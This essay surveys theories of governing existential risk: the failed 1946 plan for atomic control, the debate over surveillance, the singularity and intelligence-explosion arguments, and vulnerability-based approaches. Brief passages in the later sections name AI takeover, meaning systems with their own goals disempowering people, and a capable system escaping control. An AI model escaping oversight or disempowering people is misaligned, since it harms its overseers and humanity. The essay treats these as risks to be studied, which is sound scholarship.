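Sears named three conditions that affect which fear prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the strength and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade a government, and what political leaders believe about the threat. His case studies were atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. Many politicians now describe AI development as a race. The convention is an awkward case because states did agree to ban an entire class of weapon. But they did not agree on a system of inspection, and the Soviet Union later ran a large secret programme in violation of the ban.

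Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on this scale has succeeded, and that existing explanations are unconvincing and ad hoc. They explain the failures instead by how people think about time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time could run out, which is a much stranger idea than the defeat of a state.

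### The plan of 1946

The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the clearest test of Sears's theory. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to seek this through the United Nations, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea the following month. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted on one change, which was that the new UN Atomic Energy Commission would answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

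In Washington, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked a group of consultants for a policy. David Lilienthal led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied its central idea, an international Atomic Development Authority. This body would own and control every dangerous part of nuclear fuel production, including all uranium mines and enrichment plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Individual countries could carry out only the safer activities.

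The consultants preferred ownership to inspection because they wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear technology. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they thought a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats. Ownership would also make cheating easier to identify, because no country would be allowed to run an enrichment plant, and inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

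The consultants left out punishments because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the presidential adviser whom Truman chose as chief negotiator, thought this was a mistake. He kept most of their scheme but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he conceded that safeguards alone could not stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

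Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons. Measures to make sure states obeyed it would come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

The American proposal let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet proposal required it to disarm before controls existed. Either order left one side exposed if the other cheated. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army, and its leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Stalin was building his own bomb, and the Carnegie Endowment article argues that he would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in America's advantage, even briefly.

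A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control. According to Time magazine, the Soviets objected that inspection could not be reconciled with national security, which is almost exactly what Sears's theory would predict. The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. Shils records in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviets also refused to accept a second majority report in September 1947, and that the commission gave up after nearly two years of work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

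The case fits Sears's theory but does not show that his explanation is the right one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, expected different things from the talks and had distrusted each other since early 1945. Even if both had put humanity first, they might not have agreed on inspection. This is also a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

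Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson. A plan that would normally look naive became the official policy of the only country with the bomb, and won support from people who usually thought in terms of national power. Some of that support was cynical, and it did not last, but parts of the idea survived. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* credits the plan with establishing the basic principles of the later system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

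### Why states keep the bomb

In 1946 the United States had only a few atomic bombs. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies Sears's framework to a world with thousands of them. He asks why governments rely on nuclear deterrence if its failure could destroy the states it is meant to protect. As evidence of one risk, he cites 15 war games about a conflict over Taiwan by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The games cannot provide a probability for a real war, but they show that experienced people can fail to control escalation.

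Lewis-Jones answers that states also want "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. Routines can provide this, even dangerous ones such as a long rivalry. He quotes the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, who wrote that "conflict may benefit a state's identity even as it threatens its body". NATO has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist, which Lewis-Jones takes as evidence that possessing them has become part of how its members see themselves.

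Leaders who care only about survival will keep their nuclear weapons if they believe that disarming first would be more dangerous. The American negotiators of 1946 reasoned this way. This explanation is simpler than one based on states' attachment to being nuclear powers, though that attachment may well play a part. If the simpler explanation is right, reliable inspection and an acceptable order of steps would do more for disarmament than a change in how states see themselves.

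Lewis-Jones proposes "common security", an idea he traces to the Palme Commission of 1982. Under common security, rivals seek safety together instead of against one another. The United States, Russia and China would recognise each other's equal right to survival and sovereignty, so they would no longer need deterrence. He also accepts that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest, which brings it much closer to national security than the table suggests.

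### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with being explicit about security, which earlier writers on existential risk had mostly treated as obviously good. They have three objections to how he used the concept.

Hobson and Corry object to the idea of a single "humanity" to protect. People differ greatly in how exposed they are to disasters and in how much they do to cause them, and a policy for the species as a whole can hide both differences. Cremer and Kemp make the same point as part of a broader critique. Hobson and Corry add that powerful people have used the words "humanity" and "civilisation" before to exclude others, by deciding who counted as civilised and who was a "savage", and have committed violence in the name of both.

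Sears's other work contains a partial reply. In a paper on great powers, he compared eight leading states by whether their national capabilities could threaten humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reports that only China, Russia and the United States qualified. He concluded that their responsibilities differ from those of other states. Someone can therefore want to protect all of humanity without blaming everyone equally, though this does not settle who would make the decisions.

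Hobson and Corry also distinguish risks from threats. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and it ends if the army withdraws. A risk is a set of conditions that make some future harm possible. Those conditions never disappear completely, so a government that applies emergency powers to risks has no obvious point to stop. Scientific research, published knowledge and ordinary private behaviour could all become security matters. Hobson and Corry regard the surveillance that Bostrom sketched as the most dramatic example.

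This objection matters much more for technologies that do not exist yet than for nuclear weapons. Officials know roughly where the world's thousands of nuclear warheads are, and a treaty can specify how many to dismantle, but nobody can list future inventions in this way. Sears used the word "threat" throughout, but his framework would be easier to limit if it covered only identified technologies with a known way of causing catastrophe.

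Finally, Hobson and Corry object to Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same whatever people are protecting. Wæver derived his theory from a particular history. From about 1940, governments replaced ministries of war with institutions of "national security" and prepared for a struggle between rival societies. That way of thinking divides the world into "us" and "them". Humanity has no outside enemy, so anyone who applies this thinking to the whole planet will probably treat some human beings as the enemy. Hobson and Corry fear that a small global elite would decide who the enemy was and pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

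The 1946 talks illustrate this fear better than any example Hobson and Corry give. Baruch described his plan as the last, best hope of earth. Stalin had reason to think it would preserve an American monopoly until the Americans were satisfied with the controls. Both views were partly right. Sears blamed the failure of such attempts partly on the lack of any world body able to act for humanity. Hobson and Corry worry about what would happen if an attempt succeeded, because they argue that anyone who claims to speak for humanity also speaks for particular political interests.

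### When protection is itself the danger

A government strong enough to prevent an existential catastrophe might cause one by becoming a permanent totalitarian regime, which would itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. A world government would be unusually hard to remove because there would be no rival state to defeat it, shelter its exiles or show its subjects that people lived better elsewhere. Constant surveillance would also let it find opponents before they could organise.

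A large danger is not enough to justify extensive new powers to guard against it, because those powers can create risks of their own. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 per cent, and that new protective powers would halve it. If those powers brought more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk would rise. This calculation treats tyranny as being as bad as extinction, which many people would dispute, and nobody knows the real numbers.

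Surveillance can also do great harm without becoming permanent. A government that can watch everybody to catch a few mass murderers can use the same equipment to watch journalists, strikers and political opponents. It will be constantly tempted to do so, even if the attack that justified the system never comes.

Ćirković fears that the Ye Wenjie effect could create a vicious circle, in which gradual increases in surveillance and global policing lead to totalitarianism, which enlarges the apocalyptic residual. He expects some people under such a regime to embrace its contempt for ordinary values, and others to become so disillusioned that they hate humanity. Governments could then cite the larger number of dangerous people as a reason for more surveillance.

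How serious this is depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops a fraction *q* of would-be attackers but multiplies their number by *m*, then the number who get through changes by a factor of

*m*(1 − *q*).

The table gives some illustrative results for a population that starts with 1,000 potential attackers.

| Share of attackers stopped (*q*) | No radicalisation (*m* = 1) | Number doubles (*m* = 2) | Number rises fivefold (*m* = 5) |
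|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 50 |

A system that stops half of all attackers achieves nothing if it doubles their number, whereas one that stops 99 per cent does net harm only if it increases their number more than a hundredfold. Ćirković's circle is therefore most worrying for partial surveillance, which is what most governments could build. Switching off a strict system would also be dangerous, because the people it had radicalised would still be there. These comparisons do not establish how large *m* is.

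Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. He accepts that an unlucky world might need surveillance like the High-tech Panopticon, but he would first try to map dangerous technologies in advance and deradicalise the people who might use them. He is fairly hopeful about deradicalising people whom totalitarianism has radicalised, because their original opposition to it suggests they still have moral convictions to appeal to.

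Bostrom's sketch of the Panopticon includes some protection against abuse. Software would blur intimate images, and the system could withhold faces and names until investigators needed them. Human supervisors and automated systems would both monitor the surveillance officers. These measures might restrain a dishonest officer but would do little against a dishonest government, which could change the software and appoint the supervisors.

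Sears could reply that his framework depends on mutual restraint between states and does not require a world government. The present arrangement is also far from safe, since a few leaders can already start a war that could kill a large part of humanity. Two scholars whom Lewis-Jones discusses disagree about whether restraint is enough. Campbell Craig argues that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war could end the nuclear danger, and that the great powers must agree to create it before a nuclear war, because they could not afterwards. Daniel Deudney thinks states are far more likely to accept verified reductions in their arsenals than to give a central body decisive military power. Deudney's approach carries less risk of tyranny, but Craig would answer that it leaves in place independent states and the rivalries that led them to build the weapons.

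The safeguards that each side could accept are more similar than their arguments suggest. Bostrom would accept powers limited to the worst dangers, with most of the capacity inactive until needed. Sears's emphasis on mutual restraint implies that the strongest states would have to accept the same limits as everyone else. Hobson and Corry propose no list of safeguards, but their objections imply that the people most exposed to a danger should have a say in defining it, and that emergency powers should have a clear end.

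The authority that the consultants proposed in 1946 would have controlled mines, factories and materials, so it would have had little reason to watch ordinary people. This approach was possible because a nuclear bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants. Governments could use it for any technology with a similar bottleneck. To control a weapon that somebody could make at home from common materials, they would have to watch people instead, which would make the disagreement about surveillance much harder to settle.

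## The view that one short technological transition decides the outcome

Bostrom's urn model does not specify when a black ball will be drawn, and Sears's framework would have to work for many generations. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the decisive period to be much shorter. They think machines that can do research will compress decades of invention into a few years, and that decisions made just before and during those years will determine whether humanity survives and who controls its future. Such a period is usually called the singularity.

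### From Good to Chalmers

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as before. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

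The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" for this idea in 1983 and popularized it in a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity". Most of the later discussion took place on internet forums and in popular books. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) recounts this history in *The Singularity* and regrets that academics had largely ignored the idea. He restated Good's reasoning as an argument with explicit premises, so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected.

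The early forecasts were poor. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021, though he later disowned the estimate. Vinge gave a range from 2005 to 2030. Chalmers, who was more cautious, thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A missed date does not refute Good's mechanism, because his reasoning does not depend on when the first machine arrives.

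### Three senses of "singularity"

People use the word "singularity" in at least three senses, which Chalmers takes from a classification by Yudkowsky. The sense associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil is accelerating change, in which technology improves faster and faster, often along curves that a forecaster can extend. Vinge's sense is a horizon beyond which prediction fails, because people cannot foresee what much cleverer minds will do. Good's sense is the intelligence explosion.

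These are separate claims, and the first two are in tension because a forecaster who extends a curve assumes that the past remains a guide to the future, which Vinge denies. An intelligence explosion is a causal process, so an assessor can look for evidence of each step. Chalmers treats it as the core meaning of "singularity", and his argument concerns only that sense.

Some versions add a "speed explosion". Suppose designers double the speed of computers every two years, and are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. Chalmers acknowledges that this is physically impossible, but he sees little reason to think human brains are near the physical limits, so machines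 could still far surpass people within those limits.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
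2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The premises imply that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than many believers expect. Each premise also assumes the absence of "defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people or machines from using their abilities.

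Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to do the same much faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

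The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either, although simulated brains on fast computers might help to find another method. Programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved, so he expects AI that comes from either to lead to AI+ fairly quickly. Someone who rejects the premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, or that people can build minds as good as their own but no better.

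The third premise contains Good's idea and rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain will never exceed about 21 per cent. Both processes begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so observers could not tell from that gain which one was under way. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but suspects that a 10 per cent gain would more often lead to breakthroughs larger than 10 per cent. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks such growth assumptions go well beyond the evidence.

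Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single measure of intelligence. It requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities will then grow only as far as they depend on that one. An assessor worried about weapons therefore has to ask whether better programming also improves ability in biology or military strategy. Chalmers thinks the strength of these connections is an open question, though he expects enough of them to make an intelligence explosion important.

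He considers a lack of motivation the most likely defeater. People might decide against building AI+, or the machines might see no advantage in creating their own successors. When he discussed this with staff and cadets at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because it would fear that a foreign power would build it first.

### A century in a decade

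MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most developed current version of the view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and it does not depend on Good's feedback loop. They start from the total amount of research-related thinking done by people and machines. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of the systems about tenfold, so the effective number of AI workers was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

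New ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would take about 600 times the present research effort. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario assumes that AI does not improve its own software in a self-sustaining loop and that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, yet research effort still grows ten-million-fold over the decade. They think such a software loop is about as likely as not, and that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down.

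To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with people still thinking at their normal speed. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

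An assessor who accepts this view has to revise their estimates of when other dangers will arrive. The table shows this for three imaginary technologies, using illustrative numbers and assuming that AI makes all research ten times faster from year 10.

| Technology | Arrival at today's pace | Arrival if research speeds up in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Year 30 | Year 12 |
| B | Year 60 | Year 15 |
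| C | Year 90 | Year 18 |

In the last column, a biologist who misjudged technology B by ten years of ordinary progress would be wrong about its arrival by only one year. If the speed-up came ten years later than expected, B would arrive nine years late. The timing of AI would therefore matter much more than the details of any other field. The speed-up would also bring the dangers closer together. At today's pace, governments that began a ten-year negotiation when A appeared would finish 20 years before B. With the speed-up, B and C would both arrive during the talks.

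MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the real speed-up to be uneven, with the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments take a long time. Technologies could therefore arrive in a different order than present trends suggest.

### The list of challenges

Many people who expect superintelligence think that everything depends on whether its developers can make it share human goals. They expect it to take over if the developers fail and to solve the remaining problems if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view and describe a series of "grand challenges", including the following.

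| Challenge | Example of what could happen |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Systems with goals of their own disempower people |
| Destructive technologies | States or terrorists obtain new pathogens, drone swarms or much larger nuclear arsenals |
| Concentrated power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with machines that never disobey |
| Locked-in values | A regime copies its beliefs into AI systems and lasts indefinitely |
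| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer |
| Space | The first country to exploit resources beyond Earth comes to dominate all the others |
| Competition | Developers neglect safety to keep up with less careful rivals |
| Collective reasoning | Persuasive AI spreads falsehoods, or makes people distrust good advice |

They also list developments nobody has yet imagined and the chance of great abundance, which societies could waste or leave to a few people. Only some of these are existential risks. Societies could later correct an unfair distribution of wealth, but they might not be able to reverse an AI takeover or an entrenched dictatorship.

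Some of the dangers are physical. An attacker could secretly build a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, because the drones would all fit inside a large aircraft hangar. An effective missile defence could tempt its owner to strike first, or a rival to attack before the defence was ready. The remedies can also conflict. Merging all advanced AI work into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners but give whoever ran it enormous power.

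MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems for superintelligence to solve. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for example, which they expect late in the process. But people might seize power earlier, since AI that cannot yet take over alone could help ambitious people who already have money or soldiers. Nobody could then rely on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because those people would control it.

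Other opportunities close before the transition begins. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials in the middle of a term may still be in charge when the critical decisions are made. A fair bargain is also easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Before the race is decided, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, but the winner would no longer have that reason to share.

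They recommend preparations such as building AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, giving civil servants access to those tools, and starting work early on the rights of digital minds. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They argue that much of this would have little downside if no explosion came. That is plausible for training officials, but less so for regulation that slows AI, which would also delay the technology's benefits.

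In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Matthias Spielkamp and Angela Müller of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch object to the whole approach. They argue that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat superintelligence as inevitable, when citizens should be deciding what kinds of AI they want. They also complain of false precision, and of a concern for humanity's survival that looks neutral but draws attention away from present injustices. The charge of determinism is only partly fair, because MacAskill and Moorhouse make their forecast conditional on continued scaling and discuss ways to slow down. But most of their proposals concern how to manage the transition rather than whether to have one.

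### A short period of high risk

Toby Ord makes a related claim in *The Precipice* (2020), though his dangerous period is longer and does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945, when humanity's power to destroy itself began to exceed its wisdom. Ord expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either learn restraint or succumb to the accumulating risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called it a "time of perils" that many planetary civilisations might face.

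If safety lies on the other side, surviving the next century or two could secure an immense future. The philosopher David Thorstad asks what happens if it does not. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

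*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)^2 + (1 − *r*)^3 + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years serves as an illustration here, extended to every later century:

- With the risk in every century, the expected future is (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5 centuries.
- With this century's risk removed, it is 1 + 5 = 6 centuries.

The second line holds because this century now counts in full, and the people alive at the end of it face the same five-century future as before. Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds exactly one century. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk adds *f* centuries, however large the risk was, so halving it from 20 per cent to 10 is worth the same as halving it from 2 per cent to 1. A higher risk makes reducing it more urgent but also shortens the future that follows, and in this model the two effects cancel.

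One century of human existence is still worth a great deal. Thorstad disputes the further claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable and so outranks problems such as poverty.

He tries several changes to the model. If later centuries are better than this one, survival is worth more, but high risk still keeps the total modest. If risk is a constant 20 per cent and value grows as the square of the number of centuries, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow, a 10 per cent cut in every century's risk is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

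A later fall in risk makes a far larger difference. If, again for illustration, the risk is one in six this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk adds about 167 centuries instead of one. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10 per cent cut if the risk stayed at 20 per cent for some time and then fell.

| Risk per century after the fall | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
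|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The values are expressed as multiples of the value of the present century, and they are large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might reasonably concentrate on enjoying the time left.

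### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Existential risk is usually said to be high today because new technology has made the world dangerous. Still newer technology might make it more dangerous, so anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why that won't happen.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person and suggests it may acquire prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. He calculates that a united humanity would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and so at most 20 times as much reason to act. That calculation probably understates the benefit of unity, because it leaves out the arms races that rivalry causes. The failure of the 1946 plan for atomic energy shows how two governments can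 both face a danger that neither would have chosen, but it also shows how hard unity is to achieve. Thorstad is right that the hope for wisdom gives no basis for estimating when the risk would fall or by how much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model assumes that as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and have more to lose. A well-run society would then move workers and research into safety, and existential risk would rise for a time before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he doubts that consumption drives the risk. Bioterrorism becomes easier because biology advances, whether or not people buy more. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The predicted fall in risk also depends on societies spending their resources optimally,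 but each country has a reason to leave the cost of global safety to others.

Artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period more abruptly. A superintelligent system, or a government that controlled one, could watch for new weapons and stop anyone from using them. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions. In an earlier essay, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he concluded that arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak to establish the kind of fall in risk needed to give survival astronomical value. If he is right, people who place that value on survival need something like the singularity view.

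MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly "for many years". They also give reasons why it might fall afterwards. Richer societies might spend more on safety, and AI could help rivals verify and enforce agreements that they cannot trust today. Ultraviolet lamps to disinfect indoor air, and large stocks of protective equipment, could make an engineered pandemic less dangerous. These changes would not guarantee that the later risk is as low as one in a thousand per century.

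The risk would also have to stay low. An AI system that enforced a ban on biological weapons for a thousand years might help, but it could enforce a dictator's laws for just as long. Lasting safety therefore depends on who controls such systems when the transition ends and whether anyone can still correct them.

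## The view that risk lies in the vulnerability of societies

Most of the reasoning so far begins with a source of danger, such as an invention or a superintelligent machine. Disaster researchers usually begin with what could be harmed, such as a town, a power grid or a food supply. They work out how it could fail, and then ask what might make it fail. Some scholars think research on existential risk should follow the same order, because a civilisation could end in many ways without a spectacular cause.

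### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they first presented in 2016, Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in whatever the hazard strikes, such as houses that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, as when those houses stand in an earthquake zone. The formula multiplies the three factors, so removing any one of them removes the risk. An earthquake in an empty desert is no disaster, and neither are flimsy houses on stable ground. Nobody has units for measuring the vulnerability of a civilisation, so the formula is mainly a way of organising causes.

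Liu and colleagues criticize earlier research for concentrating on "existential hazards", events large enough to destroy humanity whatever condition it is in. They accept that a few of these exist. For example, good government would not help if a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable. But with most hazards, a robust society might survive a severe shock while a fragile one collapses after a minor one. The "boring apocalypses" in the paper's title are these collapses of fragile societies, which may happen slowly and have many causes.

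They sort vulnerabilities by how they come about.

| Type of vulnerability | Why it exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes with being human | People need food, water and air almost without interruption |
| Passive | Nobody has put a protection in place | There is no working defence against large asteroids |
| Active | People built something carelessly | Farms around the world grow the same few crops, which one disease could destroy |
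| Intended | Somebody keeps it for a purpose | Nuclear missiles stand ready to launch on warning of an attack |

The last three correspond to omission, negligence and intention in law. Law and policy can do almost nothing about ontological vulnerabilities and progressively more about the others.

A government that knows about a weakness may decide to keep it. For example, a policy of launching on warning carries some risk of accidental nuclear war because warning systems sometimes give false alarms, but the economist Kenneth Boulding observed that weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody. People also accept exposure for reasons unrelated to strategy. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans because its residents wanted to go home, even though it knew the city would remain unsafe with better defences.

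Starting from vulnerability can change the assessment of a technology. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might help catch someone engineering a pandemic. It might also help a dictatorship identify exactly whom to arrest, or undermine deterrence by revealing the location of nuclear forces whose safety depended on being hidden. An assessor working through a list of hazards could record the benefit under "pandemics" and miss the other effects. Governments may also seize on a simple technical fix and neglect harder reforms.

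They admit that attempts to reduce vulnerability can backfire in the same way, just as a medical treatment can cause a new illness. The approach also complicates assessment, and they leave open whether the gain is worth the added complexity.

### Critical systems and how failure spreads

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, offer a more practical way to organise an assessment. For each possible disaster, they ask which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption, beyond some limit, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the climate, the cells of the human body, food supplies and electricity.

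The way failures spread is as important as what fails, since a regional crop failure is not by itself a global catastrophe. Winds can carry dust around the world. Airports and computer networks can carry failures much faster, and anything that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, can spread through either. Prevention can fail for reasons ranging from individual misjudgement to rivalry between states. In the case of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, for instance, the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

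The classification is most useful when different hazards threaten the same system. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war are very different events, but each could block enough sunlight to cause years of famine. Someone who studied them separately would probably recommend asteroid deflection, volcano monitoring and disarmament. Someone who studied them together would also see a good reason to research food that does not depend on sunlight. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure which helps against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster still matter.

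The question about prevention separates cases that look identical on a list of hazards. For example, a pandemic that begins because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases needs a different remedy from one that begins with a laboratory accident, even if the virus is the same.

### Fragility and accumulation

David Manheim presented his fragile world hypothesis in 2020 as a special case of Bostrom's vulnerable world, in which the danger comes from complexity. As economies develop, their parts come to depend on one another in ways that nobody fully understands. People also forget older, simpler methods and scrap the equipment for them, so a society whose advanced systems failed might have nothing to fall back on. If Manheim is right, civilisation could become fragile enough to collapse without anyone drawing a black ball.

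Several trends fit this description. The number of airline passengers roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, which gives a new infection many more routes to spread. Most people now depend on a handful of staple grains, and on fertilisers and machinery to grow them. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, costing billions of dollars in lost trade.

Connections also protect people, because a country whose harvest fails can buy grain elsewhere. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam illustrate the trade-off with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. If, for example, each separate ladder has a 1 per cent chance of falling, one will fall on average, and the chance of losing all hundred is 1 in 10^200. If tying them together cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent,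 the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder, but the chance of losing all hundred rises to 1 in 1,000. Small disasters can therefore become rarer over a long period while the risk of a very large one grows. A decline in small disasters does not establish that this risk is growing, and there is no accepted measure of how fragile the world economy is as a whole.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. She uses the term "decisive risk" for the familiar scenario in which a very capable system escapes control and rapidly causes a catastrophe. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Liu and colleagues had earlier suggested that unemployment and propaganda caused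 by AI could damage international cooperation so badly that states could no longer deal with other dangers, such as engineered pathogens.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk affects what an assessor should examine. Tests of individual AI systems for dangerous abilities address decisive risk, but they could miss an accumulative risk entirely, because every system might pass. Assessors would also have to monitor the institutions that the systems affect.

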